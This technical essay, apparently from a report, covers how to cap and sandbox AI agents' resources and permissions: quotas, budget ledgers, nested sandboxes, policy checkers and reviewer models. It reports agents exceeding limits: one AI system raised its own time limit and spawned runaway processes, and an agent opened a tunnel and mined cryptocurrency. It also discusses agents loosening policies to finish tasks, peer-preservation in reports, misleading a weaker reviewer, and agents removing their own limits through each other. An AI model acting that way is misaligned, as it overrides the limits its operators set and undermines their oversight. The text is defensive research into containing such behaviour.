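Linux control groups arrange processes in a tree and apply limits to each branch. The children's limits may add up to more than the parent's, because the kernel also enforces the parent's limit on everything below it. The 121 agents could each have a memory cap of 100 gigabytes, and if they all ran inside one group with a 100-gigabyte cap, they could never use more than 100 gigabytes together.

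An administrator can delegate a branch to an ordinary user, who may then create and limit groups within it. The administrator still controls the limits on the whole branch, and the user cannot move processes out of it. This arrangement would suit the coding agent. It would not restrain an agent with administrator rights on the node, because that agent could change the branch's limits.

A Kubernetes quota caps the total resources that the pods in one namespace may request. The API server rejects a new pod that would exceed the quota, but lowering a quota doesn't stop pods that are already running. Quotas also aren't hierarchical, so if an agent may create namespaces, each new one starts without a quota unless another program adds one. A quota of eight GPUs limits how many the namespace can have at any moment, which allows up to 5,760 GPU-hours over a 30-day month. Enforcing a budget in GPU-hours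 requires another program that adds up the use and stops the jobs. The operations agent may change resource limits, so no quota on the company's cluster currently constrains it.

### Spending on outside services

A kernel handles a request to rent a machine for €2,000 a month as a few hundred bytes of network traffic, so it can't track the cost. The component that holds the payment credential, for example the supervisor outside the sandbox, therefore has to track spending.

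Before forwarding a model call, the supervisor can calculate the most the call could cost from the length of the input and the maximum length of the output. It sets that amount aside and returns any unspent money afterwards. Without this reservation, ten agents could each spend the same last €10, for a total of €100.

Rented machines are harder to budget for because they cost money until somebody deletes them. At €1 an hour, a machine costs €24 for a day, but €720 if nobody remembers to delete it for 30 days. The supervisor can set aside enough money to run the machine until a fixed expiry date, when a separate program deletes it.

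Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes putting compute, time, model tokens, storage, network use and money under one "resource governor". The governor runs under a different administrative identity from the agent, and the agent cannot change its limits. When the budget runs out, the agent stops and saves its state so that it can resume later. The design has no implementation. Even a complete ledger would not include resources that an agent gets from strangers. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials they had found in public places.

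### What agents use

A sensible allowance depends on how much an agent needs, which is hard to predict. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured Claude Code's processor and memory use every second on 144 programming tasks, 33 with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM‑4.7‑Flash. Each task ran in its own container with no resource limits.

Model reasoning took 40–45% of the total time, and the rest went to starting the container and the agent and running tools. Processor use averaged only 13% of one core with Haiku and 8% with GLM, so memory limited how many agents could share a machine. The harness used a steady 185 megabytes, approximately. Running tests or installing packages could raise memory use to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, usually for only a second or two.

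In the most extreme task, which involved a medical imaging library, memory use peaked at 4,060 megabytes but averaged 264, a ratio of 15.4 to 1. A hard limit at the peak would have left more than 90% of the memory idle on average, while a limit at the average would have killed the agent during its first large test. The ratio is lower for ordinary tasks, so a fixed limit usually causes less trouble than it would have here.

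Past resource use was a poor predictor of future needs. Peak memory ranged from 197 megabytes to 4 gigabytes across tasks. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent produced three different solutions. The number of conversation rounds barely predicted peak memory, because memory use depends on the program that a command starts. A single call to the same tool may run a small status query or a full set of tests.

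Killing an agent that exceeds its limit is also more disruptive than killing an ordinary web service, which another copy can replace. The agent loses the context it has built up and may take a different path on its second attempt. Some harnesses store the session elsewhere, so less would be lost.

AgentCgroup, the controller that Zheng and colleagues built, gives each command its own control group inside the agent's group. When memory runs short, kernel code slows or freezes low-priority commands instead of killing them. Before running a command, the agent can say that it expects the command to need a lot of memory. If the command fails for lack of memory, the agent gets a message with the command's peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller, such as running fewer tests at once.

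The team tested the kernel part of AgentCgroup by replaying recorded memory use from three agents at 50 times the original speed. Together the agents needed about 1,233 megabytes, but only 1,100 were available. The kernel killed one of them without AgentCgroup, while all three finished with it, and the high-priority one took only 2.8% longer. The test used no live agents, so it does not show whether agents announce their needs accurately or respond sensibly to the message. An agent that announced high needs before every command would get more memory, though never more than its whole group's limit.

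### Suspending idle agents and limiting new ones

Based on measurements by Zheng and colleagues, 121 idle agents would occupy about 22 gigabytes of memory. An operations agent's helpers may be idle most of the day. A post published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes agent-substrate, a project that suspends idle agents and resumes them on any free worker pod when they are called. The author's six agents share one worker pod as long as no two run at once. The post includes no measurements of the resources saved or of how long an agent takes to resume, and its author works on a product that uses the project.

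A fixed pool of workers also limits how many agents can be active at once, no matter how many exist. It doesn't limit their total use, because a few agents that never stop can occupy the pool for weeks. The agent that manages the pool must not be able to enlarge it for itself.

The conservation rule restricts the creation of agents only if each new agent requires a minimum allocation. Without a minimum, 121 agents could split 100 GPU-hours and receive about 50 minutes each, and an agent could keep dividing its allowance into smaller pieces. If the ledger requires at least 5 GPU-hours for each new agent, at most 20 can have that full allowance at the same time. A direct cap on the number of processes or pods is cruder, but it takes effect faster when a program starts copying itself.

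### Agents that took more than they were given

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners that generates research ideas, runs machine learning experiments and writes papers. In one run, it wrote experiment code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until a person intervened. When experiments ran over their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behavior by AI systems, reports that the system raised one limit from two hours to four.

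The developers could tell how this happened because the changes were in the code. The time limit was in a file that the system was allowed to edit, so it was not enforced the way a control group's limits are. A timer outside the container and a cap on the number of processes would have stopped both behaviors, whatever caused them. The system's research has since improved. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), it wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, though its work doesn't consistently reach even that standard.

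A more serious case involves ROME, a model for agents trained by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected attempts to probe the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining coming from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring at times when an agent was running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the relevant commands itself.

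The team also found that an agent had opened a tunnel to an outside address, which could have let someone reach the server from the internet, and that GPUs meant for training had been used to mine cryptocurrency. Neither was requested in the task prompts. The amount of computing time lost is not included in the account.

The matching times and the logs are good evidence that an agent started these actions, but they don't show why. *Let It Flow* calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but describes no experiment that tests this. It is also unclear which model was responsible. The paper links the actions to reinforcement learning but reports them in a section about collecting training data, and other models, including Claude, produced some of that data.

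According to a later statement on X, attributed to Alibaba, the model had been asked to investigate high processor use and started a miner so that it would have a suspicious process to examine. If so, the mining was a misguided way of doing the task rather than an attempt to acquire resources. The statement also said that everything happened inside an isolated sandbox, which is hard to reconcile with a tunnel to an outside address. The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) therefore goes beyond the available evidence.

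Planted instructions can also cause an agent to mine cryptocurrency. *国家互联网应急中心预警：部分智能体Skills存在“越狱”攻击与恶意挖矿风险*, a warning from China's national internet emergency center (CNCERT), describes Bonero-Miner, a package of instructions that leads agents to download a mining program. An investigator who finds a mining program should look for such a package before drawing conclusions about the model.

A quota limits how much computing a job uses but not what the job does with it, so it would have done little against ROME's mining, which ran on GPUs already allocated to the training job. Blocking outgoing connections would have been more effective, since a miner has to communicate with outside systems to earn anything. Comparing each job's GPU use with its progress would also help reveal unrelated work.

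### Fixed quotas or adaptive allocation

The usual objection to fixed quotas is that they waste capacity. In the earlier example, suppose the first child finishes after 15 of its 40 GPU-hours, while the second turns out to need 60:

| | Allowances stay fixed | Unused hours return to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| First child uses | 15 | 15 |
| Second child uses | 40, and stops 20 short | 60 |
| Parent uses | 20 | 20 |
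| Left over | 25 | 5 |

The right-hand column follows the conservation rule as strictly as the left. The rule fixes the total but lets the shares change, so much of the waste comes from refusing to reassign hours rather than from the cap.

An agent can plan the allocation of computing resources better than a program that only extrapolates from last week's use, because it can read a deployment plan or a calendar and foresee that a service will need more capacity on Friday. But an agent is too slow to handle short bursts. Zheng and colleagues argue that even an ordinary monitoring program, which takes tens of milliseconds to react, can be too late when memory use jumps by gigabytes within a second. The kernel should handle those bursts by fixed rules, and the agent can set each program's share of resources for the next hour or day.

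An agent that allocates computing resources can also be misled by those requesting them. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another sorted them by the skills they required. The first model began adding comments that listed skills the puzzles didn't involve, and the second copied these false claims. The problem went away when the researchers showed the second model only the code. An allocating agent has the same weakness if it reads claimants' own descriptions of how urgent their jobs are. It should base its decisions on measured use, queue lengths and priorities that people have set.

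An agent may also use resources that nobody thought to exclude. Dharna and colleagues describe an AI controller for a fusion reactor that kept the plasma stable with coils meant for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team not to use the method again. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it. An operations agent might similarly find spare processors on the backup servers. If those processors have to stay free for an emergency, the agent should not have permission to assign them.

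These problems are a reason for people to set an outer cap and let the agent allocate freely within it. Suppose the company's cluster has 100 processors. It could reserve 10 for the log store, the approval service and the other control services, 20 for the shop and 5 for the operations agent, and let the agent distribute the remaining 65. If an attacker misleads the agent, those 65 processors may do useless work for a night, but the shop keeps its minimum of 20 and the log store keeps recording. With fixed quotas, the agent could waste only its 5. The company has to weigh the larger possible loss under the cap against the daily cost of the capacity that fixed quotas leave idle.

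None of these limits can depend on a setting on the nodes the agent administers. The control services need separate nodes, the cloud account should cap the number of machines in the cluster, and another program should enforce the agent's own allowance.

A strict cap will sometimes be too low. If the shop appears on television one evening and needs 150 processors, the agent cannot supply them, and customers will leave. To prepare for this, the company can set up a second reserve, perhaps 50 processors for at most three hours, that the agent may use once without asking. Using it alerts an engineer, and only she can refill it.

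## Why agents sandboxing other agents is unresolved

Suppose the operations agent starts a helper agent to search the web shop's logs. The helper will read text that strangers typed, so it should run in a sandbox. The operations agent seems well placed to provide one, because it knows what the helper has to do. But "providing a sandbox" can mean three different jobs:

| Job | In the example |
|---|---|
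| Starting the sandbox | The operations agent asks for a new pod, and a fixed mechanism creates and confines it. |
| Writing the policy | Someone decides which logs the helper may read and which addresses it may contact. |
| Judging exceptions | The helper finds a database error and asks to read the database. Someone has to answer. |

Once a policy exists, starting a sandbox takes no judgment, and operating-system researchers have largely solved how to do it, even inside another sandbox. Writing the policy and deciding whether to grant exceptions do require judgment, and nobody has shown that an agent's judgment is reliable enough for either.

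### Sandboxes inside sandboxes

A recursive virtual machine runs inside another virtual machine, which may run inside a third. Ford, Hibler and colleagues (1996) explain in *Microkernels Meet Recursive Virtual Machines* why this used to be slow. A hypervisor has to catch every privileged instruction from the layer above and imitate its effect. The imitation also uses privileged instructions, which the next hypervisor down has to catch. With *n* hypervisors in a stack, one such instruction at the top causes at least 2ⁿ − 1 switches into a lower layer and back, which is 3 for two hypervisors and 31 for five.

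Fluke, the system Ford and colleagues built, avoids most of this overhead. One small kernel performs the basic operations for every layer directly, and a parent process intercepts requests only for the services it controls. Each layer slowed programs by about 0–35%, compared with 20–100% for conventional recursive virtual machines. Layers that did not interfere with memory or files caused almost no slowdown.

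Fluke gives a parent process control over a child partly by treating everything that makes up the child, including the child's own children, as part of the parent's state. The parent lends the child some of its memory, and the child can lend part of that to its own children. The parent can withdraw the memory at any time, and if a descendant then tries to use it, the kernel notifies the parent. The parent can therefore copy or delete a child and all its descendants without any information about what they do. In Unix, by contrast, a child process can outlive its parent and keep its resources.

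Second, the parent controls the child's connections to the outside. A child can communicate only through capabilities, and it gets its first ones from its parent. The parent can intercept any of these connections and inspect or change what passes through.

Fluke needed programs written for it. *The Turtles Project* (Ben-Yehuda, Day and colleagues, 2010) brought nesting to ordinary Intel computers and ran several unmodified hypervisors, including KVM and VMware, each with its own virtual machines. IBM Research writes that this work became the foundation of nested virtualization in Linux today. It also describes a common use, which is running Kata containers on Kubernetes clusters. The nodes of a cluster are often virtual machines rented from a cloud provider, so a Kata container on such a node is a virtual machine inside a virtual machine. If the company rents its nodes this way, an operations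 agent that takes full control of a node still runs on top of the provider's hypervisor.

Genode builds a system as a tree of parent and child components. According to Genode's *Recursive system structure*, a new component starts in an empty environment with a single capability, which lets it send requests to its parent. It has no information about the rest of the system. When it requests a service, the parent can provide the service itself, connect the component to another of its children, or pass the request up to its own parent. Every component that handles the request, including the first parent, can change or refuse it. Once they have all approved it, the requesting component and the service communicate directly, so the checks do not slow down later work.

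### What nesting guarantees

In these systems, a child's memory and connections come from its parent. If *A*(*x*) is the set of actions that *x* can take directly, then

*A*(child) ⊆ *A*(parent)

The same relation holds between the child and its own children, so no descendant can exceed the privileges of the parent at the top. This guarantee holds however the child behaves, as long as the underlying mechanism has no flaws.

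Like attenuation in general, this doesn't stop the operations agent from passing on all its rights, including the right to remove nodes.

Nesting also doesn't prevent a confused deputy. The helper may have no access to nodes, but if it reports that node 7 is faulty and the operations agent removes the node in response, the helper has caused an action outside *A*(child).

Sandboxing protects a parent from its child, but not the reverse. Genode compares a parent's power over its child to the kernel's, so a child has to trust its parent. An attacker who uses planted text to take over the operations agent can also control every helper beneath it.

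### Omega's nested trust domains

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, apply nesting to language-model agents. Their system, Omega, is meant to protect agents from the cloud provider, from outside attackers and from one another. It places many agents in one confidential virtual machine, because a separate machine for each agent would start slowly and use a lot of memory. AMD processors can divide such a machine into privilege levels, and Omega uses three:

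| Level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | A small monitor that measures the software at startup and controls which memory the other levels can access |
| 1 | The platform that handles storage, networks and GPUs, and the orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their requests |
| 2 | The agents and the service that runs their models |

An agent has no direct access to a disk or network. To call a tool or another agent, it sends a request to the orchestrator, which checks the request against a policy and records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

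Bodea and colleagues compared Omega with setups that give each agent its own container or virtual machine:

| Omega's cost | Against containers | Against virtual machines | Against confidential virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start an agent | 3.3 times as long | 65 times shorter | 181 times shorter |
| Memory for many idle agents | 1.54 GiB more | less than a fifth as much | less than a tenth as much |
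| Time per step of a task | 36% longer | 7% longer | 5–20% shorter |

An agent in Omega starts in about a tenth of a second, while a confidential virtual machine takes about 18 seconds. Checking a request against the policy takes about 40 milliseconds, compared with the 1.67 seconds the model takes to produce it.

The prototype behind these measurements does not yet separate the privilege levels in hardware. Bodea and colleagues measured the overhead of switching between levels in a separate test and estimated that it would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time. That is plausible because an agent switches levels only a few times per step, but it is not evidence that the separation would withstand an attack. The startup times also exclude attestation. Measuring the platform, the model and the agent took 8.3, 15.6 and 1.6 seconds respectively, though Omega can reuse most of these results.

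Omega nests agents inside the platform, not inside one another. All agents run at level 2, and level 1 keeps their memory separate. Each application has a supervisor that chooses the other agents' models, tools and contacts, but the supervisor also runs at level 2, and the orchestrator enforces its choices. An agent in Omega can therefore request a sandbox but never has to enforce one itself.

### A perfectly enforced policy can be wrong

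Bodea and colleagues tested Omega's policies against five kinds of attack, such as tricking an agent into sending out a secret key or buying an item twice. The agent ran on the open model GPT OSS 120B. The attacks succeeded in 90–100% of runs without a policy and in none with one. But the researchers wrote each policy for the attack it had to stop, and the policy against tampering with a money transfer depended on the user rejecting the wrong amount. An operations agent would have to write the helper's policy before knowing which attack to expect.

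A small error can make a policy useless. Suppose a policy allows the tool "restart_pod" at most three times, but the condition that counts the calls misspells the tool's name. The count stays at zero, so the orchestrator applies the rule correctly but never blocks a call.

A policy can also stop an attack while the agent still fails its task. The agent chose the correct tool call in 99% of cases in ordinary use, 71% when it was exposed to malicious text, and only 81% when a policy was added. For a smaller model from DeepSeek, the figures were 76%, 18% and 27%. A parent agent that sees its helper fail this often may conclude that the policy is too strict.

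People write bad policies too. A busy engineer might write one broad policy for all log searches, while an agent can write a narrow one for each. The policies a model wrote for Progent stopped most attacks on office tasks, which is some evidence that this works. But those policies limited tool calls for tasks like handling email, while a policy for a helper on a cluster has to account for what each permission leads to.

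As with Progent's policy writer, planted text can mislead the operations agent into writing a policy that grants too much access, such as to the payroll namespace. A fixed rule can reject that policy, but then the rule is what protects the payroll data, whatever policy the agent writes.

### Why a parent might loosen the rules

Developers often train agents by rewarding them for finished tasks. If the helper can't read the database, the alarm may stay unresolved, and the easiest way for the operations agent to finish is to give the helper more access. The agent doesn't have to be hostile to the rules to do this. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

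Developers can also reward agents for respecting limits. This probably helps but is hard to do well, because loosening a policy usually causes no visible harm. If a grader checks only whether the alarm was resolved, an agent that loosened the policy gets the same reward as one that found a permitted solution, or a higher reward if it finished sooner.

A rule like Progent's, which lets an agent tighten a policy on its own but not loosen it, would shift this pressure to the policy's first version. An agent that has learned that strict policies cause failures will start with a permissive one. It could also leave the helper's policy unchanged and run the forbidden command itself, using its own wider permissions.

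Fixed rules can block the most dangerous combinations at that stage. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) cites Simon Willison's warning about agents that can access private data, read untrusted content and send data out. A program can refuse any policy that gives a helper all three abilities, whatever reason the operations agent offers. The helper that reads visitors' text could then have access to private logs or outside addresses, but not both.

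### Can a model judge a more capable one?

When a helper asks for an exception, another model can answer in place of a person. The best available figures for this come from auto mode in Claude Code, where a model decides whether to approve commands. Anthropic reports that this model catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Anthropic describes the model as one layer of defense inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

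Even with the reviewer's low false-alarm rate, most blocked commands could be harmless if overeager ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 1,000 is overeager. Among 100,000 commands, the reviewer would catch 83 of the 100 overeager ones and miss 17. It would also block about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocked commands would be harmless. The person or parent agent handling appeals would soon expect every block to be a mistake.

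The reviewer is often a smaller model than the agent it reviews, because it has to check many actions quickly and cheaply. For example, Fokou tested a system that used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the reviewer. A more capable agent might write a script whose effect the reviewer doesn't understand, or give a misleading reason that the reviewer accepts.

Checking an action can be much easier than planning one. A small model acting as reviewer can recognize a command that deletes a storage volume without being able to diagnose the fault. It can also refuse whenever it is unsure, while the agent has to find an action that works. This argument for using a reviewer is good when requests are short and concrete, but weaker for a 300-line script or a series of harmless-looking steps that do damage together.

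Repeated requests also favor the agent. On a test of resistance to planted instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. In that test, people or programs attacked an agent, whereas here an agent would try to persuade a reviewer. But a helper that keeps getting answers from the same reviewer can also learn which requests succeed. The company can limit this by ending the helper's session after a few refusals.

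### Reviewers that fail together

A second reviewer seems like an obvious improvement. If each reviewer misses a share *q* of overeager actions, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss the same action with probability

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.17, the results depend heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation | Both reviewers miss an action | At least one of ten actions gets past both |
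|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 65% |
| 1 (they always fail together) | 17% | 84% |

The right-hand column is calculated as if the ten actions were independent, although an agent that has found a weakness may use it again. The whole table is illustrative, because Anthropic's figure is for one reviewer and the correlations are invented.

A second reviewer adds nothing if it fails whenever the first does, and two copies of one model nearly do. They had the same training, so an explanation that misleads one will probably mislead the other. In Fokou's system, helpers use the same model as their parent by default. If the operations agent sends a diagnosis to an identical model for review, the reviewer's agreement is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

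Models from different developers should fail together less often, but they have still learned from much of the same text and would read the same misleading log. Combining different methods is more promising, because a fixed rule against deleting volumes applies no matter how convincing the agent's explanation is, and a person can look at the node itself. However, adding a second reviewer causes more false alarms. If either reviewer can block a command, the share of harmless commands blocked may rise from 0.4% to as much as 0.8%.

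### Would a model stop another model?

A reviewing agent may have to recommend shutting another agent down, as well as refuse its requests. Peer-preservation means that a model acts to keep another model running when its instructions require the opposite. For example, the operations agent might leave failures out of its report on a helper's work if a poor report would lead to the helper's deletion.

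Such a result would be hard to interpret. The agent might favor other models, but it might also avoid destructive steps in general, write generous reviews out of habit or treat the situation as fiction. An experiment could separate these explanations by replacing the helper with an ordinary program that faces the same deletion. If the agent protects the program just as often, the helper being a fellow model doesn't explain its behavior. The agent should also be able to finish its task without the helper, since otherwise it has an ordinary reason to keep the helper.

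The July attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence of how agents treat other agents that misbehave, since a few agents tried to limit the damage while hundreds took part.

The company can protect itself without settling the question of motive. It can let a reviewer stop a helper early without making shutdown depend on the reviewer's agreement. If a separate program deletes every helper after an hour, a lenient reviewer can't keep one running longer.

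### What siblings can share

Two helpers whose permissions are harmless separately may be dangerous together, for instance if one can read private logs and the other can contact an outside address. Strict nesting would route everything between them through their parent, which is slow. The Cambridge CAP computer, an earlier machine with nested processes, enforced such a rule, and its designers found more than two levels impractical. Fluke therefore lets siblings communicate directly unless the parent intervenes.

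Careful rules can prevent some kinds of collusion. In Genode, each component has a memory account. Without another rule, a helper could give control of its account to an accomplice elsewhere in the tree, which could then empty it. The helper's parent would not get its memory back when it deleted the helper. Genode prevents this by allowing transfers only between an account and one fixed reference account, which for a child is its parent's.

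Information is harder to control than memory, because copying it leaves the original in place. Agents can communicate through anything that several of them can read and write to. OpenAI's agents, for example, set up a message board in a package service.

The company could cut every direct connection between helpers. This is worth doing because it would prevent most accidental sharing, but the parent can still pass planted text from one helper to another if it includes the first helper's report in the second's instructions. Blocking this route too would prevent helpers from building on each other's work.

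### When a report seems better than its sources

Like the summaries in Red Hat's design, a helper's report can look more reliable than the text it is based on. When a helper reports a visitor's claim that node 7 is failing, the claim looks like a finding, even though it would look suspicious in the original log full of search terms.

Helpers can reduce this risk as well as create it. Anthropic notes that a helper can read untrusted content and return only structured facts, which keeps the raw text away from the main agent. For example, the operations agent might accept only a node's number and its error count from the log helper, since two numbers can't contain a planted instruction.

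The helper's reports can still be false. If an attacker causes the helper to report 5,000 errors on a healthy node, the operations agent may remove it. The report should therefore have the same trust level as the logs it is based on, and the operations agent should check the error count with a monitoring program before it acts. This check works only for facts that a program can measure, not for judgments such as "the last update probably caused this", which are the kind of answer that makes a helper worth using.

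### Two agents that administer each other

Suppose the company runs agent *A* on one cluster and agent *B* on another, and each agent administers the cluster the other runs on. Each agent's permissions cover only the other's cluster, so a quick check would find no agent that administers its own confinement.

The check would be wrong. As before, let *E* be everything that confines, records, supplies or restarts an agent, and *R* everything the agent can change. *A* can change whatever confines *B*, so *E*(*B*) ⊆ *R*(*A*). This includes the container that holds *B*'s credentials. With those credentials, *A* can do everything that *B* can do, so *R*(*B*) ⊆ *R*(*A*). But *B* can change whatever confines *A*, and therefore

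*E*(*A*) ⊆ *R*(*B*) ⊆ *R*(*A*)

*A* and *B* can each remove their own limits by going through the other. Adding a third agent to watch both doesn't help if either of them can administer it.

The company can look for such loops by drawing an arrow from each agent to every agent whose limits it can change. If the arrows form no loop, at least one agent has no arrow pointing to it, so a fixed mechanism or people control its limits. In a loop, each agent's limits can be changed by another agent, and there may be no fixed outer limit.

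Loops can arise between agents that nobody thinks of as administrators. Fokou mentions a case in which a hijacked GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote malicious instructions into Claude Code's configuration files. If two coding agents on one machine can edit each other's settings, an attacker who controls one can probably control both.

When two agents administer each other, either can act alone, so an attacker has to mislead only one of them. The rule that two people must approve a dangerous action may look similar, but under that rule nothing happens unless both agree. The company could get a second opinion on each change by requiring both agents to approve it, as long as neither can edit the program that counts the approvals.

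### One checker for parent and child

Fokou's design, Parallax, avoids most of these problems by giving no agent authority over another agent's limits. Agents can only propose actions. A separate program called the engine holds the tools and passes every proposal through a checker before carrying it out.

The agent can delegate a task to helpers under these conditions:

1. Each helper runs in its own process with the same restrictions as its parent.
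2. The parent chooses the helper's tools at the start. The helper has no means of finding or loading others.
3. Every tool call goes through the same checker, which is no more lenient because the parent requested the work.
4. A helper cannot start helpers of its own, read its parent's memory or contact other helpers directly.

The parent still sets a small part of the policy by choosing the tools, but the checker blocks forbidden actions even if the parent allows more tools than necessary. The one-level limit also prevents long chains of delegation, in which each agent relies on a summary of a summary.

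The checker combines methods that should fail in different ways. Fixed rules decide the clear cases. Then 37 patterns and a trained classifier are used to detect signs of attack, and either can block the action. Doubtful cases go to a separate language model, up to 100 a day by default. If a case is still unclear, the checker asks the user and refuses the action if there is no answer within five minutes. The rules that protect the checker's files are compiled into the program, so an agent can't switch them off through a settings file.

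Fokou tested the design by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent. The test program skipped the model and sent 280 harmful or suspicious tool calls straight to the checker. This is a sensible way to test a boundary, because the result doesn't depend on how well the agent's model behaves. In its normal configuration, the checker blocked 98.9% of the attacks, letting about three through, and wrongly blocked nothing. In its strictest configuration, it blocked every attack. But Fokou built the system and ran the tests alone, and attackers who study the checker might find actions that the test set lacks.

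The reviewing model receives only the proposed action and its contents, not the conversation. This gives a persuasive agent little opportunity to influence the review, but it also leaves the reviewer without the information to determine whether node 7 is the faulty one. Using the same checker for both agents can ensure that the helper's request gets the same scrutiny as the parent's, but the checker would still lack the information to judge whether the request is right.

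Like AgentKernel, Parallax assumes that no attacker can alter the computer it runs on, so its engine would have to run on a machine that the operations agent doesn't administer.

### An outer limit that no agent can edit

An outer limit restricts what any agent may set up for another, whereas a common checker examines individual actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes such a limit for applications that agents can reorganize at runtime. People write a specification that lists the application's agents, tools, data sources and the points where a person must decide. The specification also contains a "behavioral envelope", which limits what the agents may do and how they may change the application. Agents can rearrange the application within these limits, while separate programs check the changes and the messages between components.

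Agents must not be able to change the specification, or the envelope becomes one more setting that an administrator can adjust. Genode is a useful model because the component at the root of its tree has no configuration options for an administrator to loosen. That component's only policy is to start the first child and give it all available resources. Owners can make the rest of the system as flexible as they like, because every choice is limited to what the root provides.

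The company could apply the same idea to the operations agent's helpers. A small service on a machine outside the agent's control would start them, and the agent could choose any settings within fixed limits:

| Setting | What the operations agent may choose | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of helpers | How many to start | Five at a time |
| Further delegation | Nothing | Helpers cannot start helpers |
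| Access to logs | Any of the web shop's logs | No payroll logs |
| Network | Nothing | Only the service that runs the model |
| Changes to the cluster | Nothing | Helpers can only read |
| Lifetime | Up to one hour | The service deletes the helper after an hour |

Engineers would set the outer limits and change them when a new kind of task requires it. If the operations agent needed a sixth helper at night, it would have to wait or do without.

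These limits have to be wide enough for every legitimate task, so the operations agent could still give a helper more access than its task requires. The agent might also misread the helper's report and make a bad change with its own permissions. But the worst policy the agent could write would let a helper read all of the shop's logs for an hour and send them only to the model service and the operations agent itself.
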